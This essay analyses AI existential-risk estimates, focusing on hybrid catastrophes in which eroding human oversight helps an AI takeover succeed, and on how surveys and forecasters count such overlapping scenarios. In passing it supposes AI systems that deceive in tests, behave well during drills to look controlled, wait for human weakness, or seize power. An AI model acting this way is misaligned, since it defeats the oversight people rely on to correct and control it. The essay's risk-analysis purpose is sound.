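Keeping oversight intact would not prevent every hybrid catastrophe. Oversight erodes in 40% of futures, and 5% of those, or 2 percentage points, would have had a takeover even with good oversight. If erosion never prevents a takeover, these 2 points are all among the 8 points of hybrids, so good oversight would have prevented the other 6. Preventing takeovers would have saved people in 7 of the 8 points, because the remaining point would have become slow disempowerment instead. Since 6 and 7 add up to 13, which is 5 more than 8, at least 5 of the 8 points must be hybrids that either measure alone could have prevented.

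Erosion might sometimes prevent a takeover, though, because AI systems that already achieve most of their goals through delegation have less reason to seize anything. In that case, some of the 2 points belong to futures where erosion prevented a takeover, and good oversight would have prevented more than 6 points of hybrids. The total reduction would still be 10 points.

If analysts file every hybrid catastrophe under one cause, the percentages add up to 100, but they badly understate how much risk could be removed by preventing the other cause. Takeovers account for only 20% of the risk when hybrids are filed under erosion, and erosion accounts for only 27% when they are filed under takeover, yet preventing either one would remove 67%.

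Shares that add up to 100% don't prove that every case had a single cause either. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine two people who are exposed to the same two hazards and both fall ill. Either hazard alone would have made the first person ill, but the second fell ill only because of the combination. Removing either hazard would have saved only the second person, so each hazard has a preventable share of 50%. The shares would be the same if one hazard had harmed only the first person and the other only the second.

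### Dividing a budget

Suppose keeping oversight intact and preventing takeovers would each cut the risk by 10 points on its own, but there are only 15 points to remove. A government that did both would cut the risk by 15 points, because whichever measure came first would remove 10 and the other would remove the remaining 5. Crediting each measure with 7.5 points gives the correct total, but neither would remove 7.5 points, whether it came first or second.

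The effects of less ambitious programmes overlap too. Halving the chance that oversight erodes would cut the total risk from 15% to 10%. Halving the chance of takeover, with and without good oversight, would also cut it to 10%. Doing both would cut it to 6.25%, a reduction of 8.75 points, not the 10 points given by adding the separate reductions. A government that has already paid for one programme should therefore judge the other by how much further it would reduce the risk.

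This follows from Rothman and Greenland's general point about disease that the strength of a cause depends on how often the other causes it needs are present. While takeovers are possible, the erosion of oversight raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 30%. If people make takeovers impossible, erosion raises it from zero to 12.5%. The risk that erosion adds is halved, from 25 percentage points to 12.5, although oversight is no stronger.

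In other cases, two measures are worth more together than separately. In the laboratory example, restoring oversight alone would have achieved nothing, and preventing the takeover alone would only have delayed the catastrophe, but doing both would have prevented it. A budget committee that assessed each measure separately might have rejected both.

Equal preventable shares don't justify equal spending, because a preventable share measures the effect of removing a cause completely, which no government can buy. Suppose $1 billion could either lower the chance of erosion from 40% to 36% or cut the chance of takeover by a quarter in every future. The first option would reduce the total risk by 1 point and the second by 2.5. Takeover prevention would be the better purchase here, but different prices could reverse the result. Agreement about who is to blame wouldn't settle how to spend the money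 either. A company might deserve most of the blame for dismantling its safeguards, but an emergency shutdown system might still be the cheapest way to prevent the disaster.

### Central control and distributed monitoring

Kasirzadeh proposes different governance for each of her two types of risk. For decisive risk she recommends central control, similar to the international arrangements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It would include international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risk she recommends a network of oversight bodies that each watch one part of society and share data. They would try to detect when accumulated disruptions were approaching a dangerous threshold, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system.

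She proposes combining the two in a tiered framework, so a government wouldn't have to choose between them. She also wants safety researchers to give equal attention to superintelligence and to how social harms could add up to an existential threat. The preventable shares in the 15% example are a reason to work on both, but they don't determine how to divide the effort.

The framework could still miss hybrid catastrophes. The network would monitor for disruptions, but in the standard hybrid case there may be none while oversight erodes. The grid keeps running, the AI reviewers find more bugs than people did, and nothing crosses a threshold. To notice the problem, the oversight bodies would also have to measure what people can still do for themselves.

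Central control has a different weakness, since it may depend on the oversight that is eroding. A rule that human experts must approve every advanced system before its release could work well while the experts understand what they are approving, but it would do little once they rely on AI summaries they can't check. In the 15% example, a defence against takeover that works only where oversight is intact can remove at most the 3 points of takeovers without erosion, which leaves 12%. A defence that works regardless of oversight, such as a physical way to cut power to data centres that doesn't involve AI, could in principle prevent the hybrid takeovers as well and leave 5%. It is therefore useful to ask whether a measure against takeover would still work after ten years of delegation.

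The two tiers would also need to act on each other's findings. One body might know that a new system had behaved deceptively in tests, while another knew that power companies had closed their control rooms. Neither fact alone would be an emergency, but together they would be a good reason to keep that system away from the grid. Kasirzadeh says the oversight bodies should share data, but she doesn't specify who would have the authority to make such a decision, or how they would make it.

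### Testing for weakness

Vredenburgh bases her case for AI stress tests on financial crises, her main example of accumulative risk. A financial crisis happens when a triggering event acts on weaknesses that closely connected banks share, not because any single bank is powerful enough to manipulate the world economy into one. She therefore wants regulators to test the resilience of the whole system.

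Such tests suit hybrids well because they check the background condition, whatever the trigger. For example, an annual drill for the grid engineers could show that oversight was eroding even if the AI systems had never misbehaved.

The comparison with banking is imperfect because misaligned AI systems, unlike a market crash, might wait until people were weakest, or cooperate during a drill so that the engineers appeared to be in control. Testers should therefore assume an opponent looking for the weakest point, and run the stress test without help from the systems they are testing. Passing would still be weaker evidence of resilience than passing a bank's stress test, since nobody knows how capable the opponent would be.

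### Waiting for an accident

A ban on the most powerful AI would prevent more hybrid catastrophes than most other measures, because it would remove the systems capable of a takeover. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely than careful argument to lead to such a ban. Vredenburgh agrees with them about decisive risk and adds a reason to doubt that careful argument would lead to one.

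Vredenburgh's reason concerns the precautionary principle, which is roughly that governments should not choose policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess one decision or many together. Because each new AI system adds so little risk, governments following the principle would probably allow each system if they assessed it alone, but be cautious if they assessed all of them together. Politicians have to choose between these two ways of assessing risk, and Vredenburgh is pessimistic about their choice because they have been so short-sighted about climate change. The same difficulty arises with oversight, because each closure of a control room looks harmless unless the closures are assessed together.

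That leaves accidents, but Vredenburgh doubts that one would prompt a ban in time when the risk is accumulative, because some systems withstand shocks until they reach a tipping point, as the banks did. Remaining safeguards could hide the erosion of AI oversight in the same way, because each time they stopped a misbehaving system, people might conclude that oversight was working.

She also raises a moral problem. A regulator who deliberately leaves safety rules weak so that an accident will happen, believing that nothing else would create enough support for a ban, is using the victims as a mere means of protecting everyone else. A regulator who keeps the rules loose only to promote economic growth doesn't intend the harm, which some moral theories treat as an important difference. But then nobody is aiming for an accident that is severe enough to bring about a ban without being existential.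 Vredenburgh concludes that if decision-makers respect this moral limit, humanity's survival will depend largely on luck.

In the hybrid case, people could probably stop an attempted takeover after it had gone far enough to frighten them, while oversight is still strong. As oversight weakens, an attempt that gets that far becomes more likely to succeed.

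## How surveys and personal estimates handle overlapping scenarios

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate how often lost oversight leads to a takeover. The available estimates are judgements that people have given in surveys, interviews and online discussions. Whether an estimate includes hybrid catastrophes depends on the wording of the question and how each person understood it.

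### Dividing catastrophes among five scenarios

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey in which they asked researchers directly about the pathways to an existential catastrophe from AI. They invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that such a catastrophe had occurred, then divide 100% of the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. The scenarios were a takeover by a single superintelligence, the slow and sudden scenarios from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a war, and deliberate misuse of AI. The answers are too old to show what researchers think now, but anyone running a similar survey today would face the same problems.

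The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. Many respondents had strong views even though the medians for the five scenarios were similar. Each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Their confidence in these views was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

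The six medians add up to at most 82.5%. Medians don't have to add up to 100% even when each respondent's answers do, so the shortfall isn't a mistake. An example with three invented respondents shows why.

| | Takeover | War | Slow loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Respondent B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Respondent C | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
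| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

The median estimate for a scenario can be low even when a few respondents think it very likely, so the medians for several scenarios can add up to less than the median for the group. This happened in the survey. The medians for the superintelligence scenario and the two halves of Christiano's account add up to 37.5% at most, but the median of respondents' combined estimates for the three was 50%. To estimate the probability of a group of scenarios, an analyst has to add up each respondent's estimates for those scenarios before taking the median.

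The results also assume that a catastrophe has happened, so they don't show how likely any scenario is overall. For example, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that these respondents may have come to expect other scenarios to happen first, without finding a sudden takeover any less plausible in itself. If someone gives superintelligence a 5% chance and all AI catastrophes together a 10% chance, superintelligence makes up half the total. If she then learns of other dangers that raise the total to 20%, its share falls to a quarter, though she still gives it a 5% chance.

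### Where the hybrids went

The survey had no option for a hybrid, and one catastrophe could fit several of its options. A respondent who expected both halves of Christiano's account, with the sudden failure beginning during a war, could have chosen the slow half, the sudden half or war. Clarke and colleagues named the mutual exclusivity of the scenarios as a particular limitation and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

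Requiring the answers to total 100% makes each respondent count a hybrid once, but doesn't specify which category it belongs in. Suppose three respondents all accept the invented example's probabilities of 3% for takeover alone, 8% for the hybrid and 4% for slow disempowerment. A survey asks them to divide these catastrophes between "takeover" and "slow loss of control".

| Where they put the hybrids | Takeover | Slow loss of control |
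|---|---|---|
| Under takeover | 73% | 27% |
| Under slow loss of control | 20% | 80% |
| Half under each | 47% | 53% |

The three agree about everything that might happen, but their answers make them seem to disagree seriously. Some of the disagreement Clarke and colleagues found could be of this kind, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

A survey could instead ask for the probability that a takeover was involved and, separately, the probability that slow erosion was involved, with no required total. All three respondents would then answer 73% and 80%. Because every catastrophe in the example involves at least one of the two, the 53% by which these answers exceed 100% is the hybrids' share. Requiring answers to total 100% hides this overlap.

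The "other" option had a similar problem. At least a few of the respondents who described what they had in mind gave variations on the superintelligence scenario or on Christiano's account, so the 20% median for "other" can't be read entirely as belief in unfamiliar dangers.

### What counted as an AI catastrophe

Clarke and colleagues defined an AI catastrophe as an existential catastrophe that people could have prevented by developing, using or governing AI differently. This resembles Lewis's test for causes. It easily covers hybrids, since better governance could have preserved the oversight or prevented the takeover. It also covers futures in which AI harms nobody but people use it so badly that humanity falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

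One reader pointed out that the survey's definition can count a nuclear war as an AI catastrophe. Suppose nobody has built highly capable AI by 2050, and a nuclear war that year causes an existential catastrophe that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. The war counts because people could have avoided it by developing AI differently. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases, but they accepted that respondents might not have read the definition that way. Another reader objected to combining harm from too much AI with harm from too little, since the two call for opposite measures. Clarke and colleagues replied that humanity could have avoided both by making different decisions about AI, and that the survey was about scenarios rather than remedies.

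The breadth of the definition affects every percentage in the survey. In the 15% example, takeovers make up 11 of the 15 points, or 73%. If a respondent also adds 5 points for nuclear wars that AI could have prevented, takeovers make up 11 of 20 points, or 55%. Two respondents could therefore give different answers because one had thought of such wars and the other hadn't.

### What AI Impacts asks

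The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its latest results, collected in December 2024, appeared in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In its main question on existential risk, AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in the latest survey was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In 2023, the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

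Because this question joins extinction and disempowerment with "or", respondents estimate the chance of at least one of them and don't have to decide whether an extinct humanity is also disempowered. The question doesn't mention speed, so a hybrid scenario counts toward the answer, but only once. This is a better way to get a total than adding up scenarios. But someone who answers 10% might expect only sudden takeovers, only slow decline or a mixture, and might never have thought of a hybrid.

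The question also doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment, and no other question in the survey does so cleanly. In the closest one, researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave this worst category at least 10%. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* instead reports the share who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment, which was between 41.2% and 51.4%, depending on the wording.

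Disempowerment doesn't necessarily explain the difference. Extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome, so respondents could have counted disempowerment as one too. A reader in the online discussion *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested the opposite, that some researchers might think severe disempowerment is good. The questions also differ in what they assume about AI, and one offers five outcomes while the other asks about a single event. These percentages are shares of researchers, so subtracting one from another wouldn't give the probability of any outcome.

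In 2023, AI Impacts also asked narrower versions of its question, including one about catastrophes within the next 100 years and another about catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer to the control question was 10%, twice the median for the general question, even though loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. Naming a particular danger may have made it easier to imagine.

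For the latest survey, Portfolio also gives combined results from three wordings of the question. Of 1,489 researchers, 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The combined result is a fair summary of how worried researchers are, but it isn't an estimate for one well-defined event if only some of them were asked about a century or about loss of control.

The survey comes closer to measuring pathways in a question about how much concern various developments deserve over the next thirty years. Substantial or extreme concern was the answer of 83% of researchers for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. These percentages can add up to far more than 100% because researchers could express concern about every item. Several of the items resemble the parts of Kasirzadeh's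 perfect storm. But a researcher who worries about both manipulation and misaligned AI might expect two separate problems or expect one to contribute to the other, and the survey has no question that distinguishes the two. Concern ratings also aren't probabilities, and manipulation can deserve great concern without threatening humanity's future.

The researchers who responded may not be typical of the field. About 10% of those invited took part, and Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its sample. Who is asked can affect estimates more than any overlap between scenarios. Before a public discussion at Harvard University, the audience answered an adapted version of the 2023 question and gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. *Views on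 AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to the self-selected audience and partly to changes in the question.

### One main cause, or twenty-four separate risks

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models also had to name one primary cause from four categories, which included competitive pressure, organisational failure and malicious use. Suppose a company that is racing its rivals cuts back on safety reviews, and its AI then takes over. Competition, organisational failure and the AI's own behaviour all contributed, but the format allows only one answer. A tally of primary causes could therefore give competition a small share even if competition contributed to most of the catastrophes the models described. (The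 models' answers aren't independent of the human ones either, since they learned from text in which people discuss these risks.)

Surveys lose information in the same way when they allow only one answer. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

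*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the opposite design. Its 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk separately, and for 18 of them they put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. "Catastrophic" here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of existential. Eighteen risks at 10% each would add up to 180%, so the figures can't be shares of one total. With each risk at 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10% if the same disaster caused the harm in all 18 cases, and 85% if the risks were independent. We can't tell from the separate figures where in this range the answer lies. Hybrids could be one reason for overlap, for example if concentrated power and a cyberattack contributed to the same disaster.

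### Seventy to eighty per cent by 2100

People who give personal estimates can explain them in a way that survey respondents usually can't. In a 2025 interview, Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, to divide the probability of a bad outcome between acute and gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud answered with a single estimate of 70% to 80% for "doom" by 2100.

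His figure almost certainly includes hybrids. Earlier in the interview, he said that in the most likely future, gradual disempowerment gets some way before people fail at alignment or a much faster takeover happens. This may be why he didn't divide the total, since his leading scenario fits both categories. But he didn't say whether the gradual part would help the takeover succeed or merely come before it, and the pathway is a hybrid only if it helps. The most likely scenario also doesn't necessarily account for most of the 70% to 80%.

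Duvenaud defines doom by its result, a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, though people might still exist in some form, such as poor-quality digital copies that nobody ever runs. He also counts a future in which competition replaces humanity with more capable beings, even fairly interesting ones. He told Wiblin that if he considered such a future good, his estimate would be only 5% to 10%, mainly for the risk that a single stable power gets its values badly wrong. Most of his estimate therefore depends on a value judgement that another forecaster could reject while agreeing with all his predictions. Comparing his figure with the 10% from AI researchers without mentioning this would be misleading.

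### Ten times less likely than what?

The "ten times less likely" guess in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* covers only futures in which everyone loses control even though AI is well aligned. If AI systems are misaligned and decades of delegation help them take over, the essay counts the result under misalignment. If delegation leaves a few dozen people in charge, it counts the result under concentration of power.

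Slow erosion can play a large role even if the figure for this narrow category is low. In the 15% example, if only 1 of the 4 percentage points of slow disempowerment involves well-aligned AI, the essay's category is one-fourteenth as likely as everything else combined. Erosion is still involved in 12 of the 15 points. Duvenaud disagrees with the essay, especially about whether the people at the top would lose control, but the gap between their figures exaggerates the disagreement.

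*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is also less dismissive in its later, rougher notes, where it tries to build the strongest version of the argument and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People who want truthful AI deploy less of it, so they control a shrinking share of the economy. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned, so the guess about solved alignment doesn't cover this scenario either.

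### Forty per cent and ten per cent

In the online discussion where Douglas linked gradual disempowerment to takeover risk, one commenter put the probability of something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy, at about 40%. The same commenter gave a 20% chance that AI systems would secretly work against their developers, and a 10% chance that this would lead to a direct takeover despite measures to control them.

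If the 40% for concentration of power and the 10% for direct takeover don't overlap, they total 50%. If every direct takeover also counts as a concentration of power, the total is only 40%. The total is above 50% if both figures leave out hybrids, the takeovers that succeed because people have already handed over too much. That would happen if "direct" excludes hybrids and the 40% excludes every takeover. The comment gives no way to choose between these readings. It's also unclear whether all of the 40% is existential, since people have lost democracies before and recovered them.

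The commenter had also added an earlier participant's estimates of a 20% chance of scheming and perhaps a 10% chance that, "even absent scheming", AI systems would lie egregiously, and called the total a risk of about 30%. If the 10% applies only to the 80% of futures without scheming, the total is 20% + 8% = 28%. The difference hardly matters here, but adding larger probabilities this way would overstate the total by much more.

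### Estimates of extinction alone

Other estimates are for a specific end state, human extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no stated deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

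As worded, all three figures include hybrids that end in extinction before any deadline and exclude those that leave disempowered survivors. A short deadline also excludes some slow extinctions. If people lost control in 2034 and died out in 2045, Hubinger's ten-year figure would exclude the catastrophe, even though it became irreversible well before the decade ended. Irving's figure would include it.

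Williams's 70% applies only to futures without regulation or a slowdown, so it isn't an estimate of the total risk. Someone who gave those futures a 50% chance, and put the risk in the others at 10%, would get a total of 35% + 5% = 40%. Readers may compare such figures when news reports print them side by side, but the difference between the 50% and 70% estimates could come entirely from the deadline and the condition.

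### Splitting a category raises the total

Even a clear definition may not produce stable answers, because people's estimates depend on how finely a question divides the possibilities. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler demonstrated this in their 1994 paper on support theory. They asked 120 Stanford undergraduates about causes of death in the United States. Some students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death fell into a given category. Others estimated the probabilities of the category's parts, which together covered the same deaths.

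| Category | Estimate for the whole | Estimates for the parts | Sum of the parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | Heart disease 22%, cancer 18%, other 33% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | Accident 32%, homicide 10%, other 11% | 53% | 8% |

Students who considered accidents alone gave them as much probability as other students gave to all unnatural causes together. Tversky and Koehler's explanation is that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. A description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

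P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)],

where s is support. Splitting A into parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid, so the parts usually have more support together than the whole did. Suppose "AI takeover" has a support of 2 and "no takeover" has 8, which gives a probability of 20%. If "takeover against working safeguards" and "takeover after safeguards have eroded" have a support of 1.5 each, the probability of a takeover rises to 3 ÷ 11, or 27%, although nobody has learned anything new.

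The higher estimate is sometimes more accurate. Splitting the category brought the students' estimates closer to the truth for natural causes but further from it for unnatural ones. AI catastrophes have no record of actual shares to check estimates against. A list of pathways might correct people's failure to think of hybrids or make them overestimate anything described vividly.

Requiring a total of 100% doesn't solve the problem. In a 2005 paper, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported five studies in which people had to divide probability among all the listed options. The answers leaned towards equal shares for every option, however the researchers had drawn up the list. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving each option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision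 analysis also showed it.

The mean answers for the five named scenarios in Clarke and colleagues' survey were all between 15% and 18%, close to the 16.7% that an equal split among six options would give. Fox and Clemen's explanation would predict this, but averaging strongly opposed opinions could produce the same result. The individual answers were fairly spread out, so both explanations remain possible. They differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the scenario, compared with about 28 if the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option.

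Because of this bias, adding a hybrid option to a survey can raise the total share that respondents give to takeover. Suppose a respondent believes that 40% of AI catastrophes would involve a takeover, but her answers fall halfway between her belief and an equal split across the options. With two options, takeover and no takeover, she gives takeover 45%, halfway between 40% and 50%. If the survey then splits takeover into "takeover alone" and "hybrid", an equal split would give the two a combined 67%, so she gives them 53%. The added option alone makes takeovers appear to account for most of the risk.

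Other details of a question can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) notes that in a 2023 survey on existential risk, a change of wording altered respondents' estimates by a factor of 750,000. An error of that size would be far larger than any error from double counting hybrids, so researchers should test a survey's wording before relying on its results.

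### A question about hybrids

A survey could ask about hybrids without putting them on a list. It would first explain that something "contributes" to a catastrophe if, without it, the catastrophe would not have happened or would have happened later. It could then ask three questions in order:

1. What is the probability that by 2100 AI will have caused human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of people's meaningful influence over the future? Count each future once, and date the catastrophe to the point when people can no longer reverse it.
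2. If this happens, what is the probability that an abrupt event lasting less than a year, such as AI systems seizing control, contributes to it?
3. If an abrupt event contributes, what is the probability that a loss of human oversight over several years also contributes?

Multiplying the three answers gives the probability of a hybrid in which oversight erodes. Someone who accepted the 15% example would answer 15%, 73% and 55%, for a product of 6%. The example puts hybrids at 8% because it also includes 2 percentage points of takeovers that would have succeeded even against good oversight, which the definition of "contributes" excludes.

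Half the respondents should get the last two questions in the opposite order, with erosion before the abrupt event. In the example, erosion contributes to 67% of catastrophes, and an abrupt event contributes to 60% of those, so the answer is again 6%. Comparing the two groups' results would show how much the order of the questions matters. This comparison wouldn't detect every bias, because yes-or-no questions may pull answers towards 50% in either order.

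Researchers should multiply each respondent's total risk by their hybrid share before averaging. Suppose one respondent puts the total risk at 20% and thinks half of it is hybrid, while another puts it at 2% and thinks none of it is. Their hybrid estimates are 10% and zero, with a mean of 5%. Multiplying the mean risk of 11% by the mean hybrid share of 25% would give only 2.75%, because it ignores that the respondent with the higher total risk also gives hybrids a larger share.
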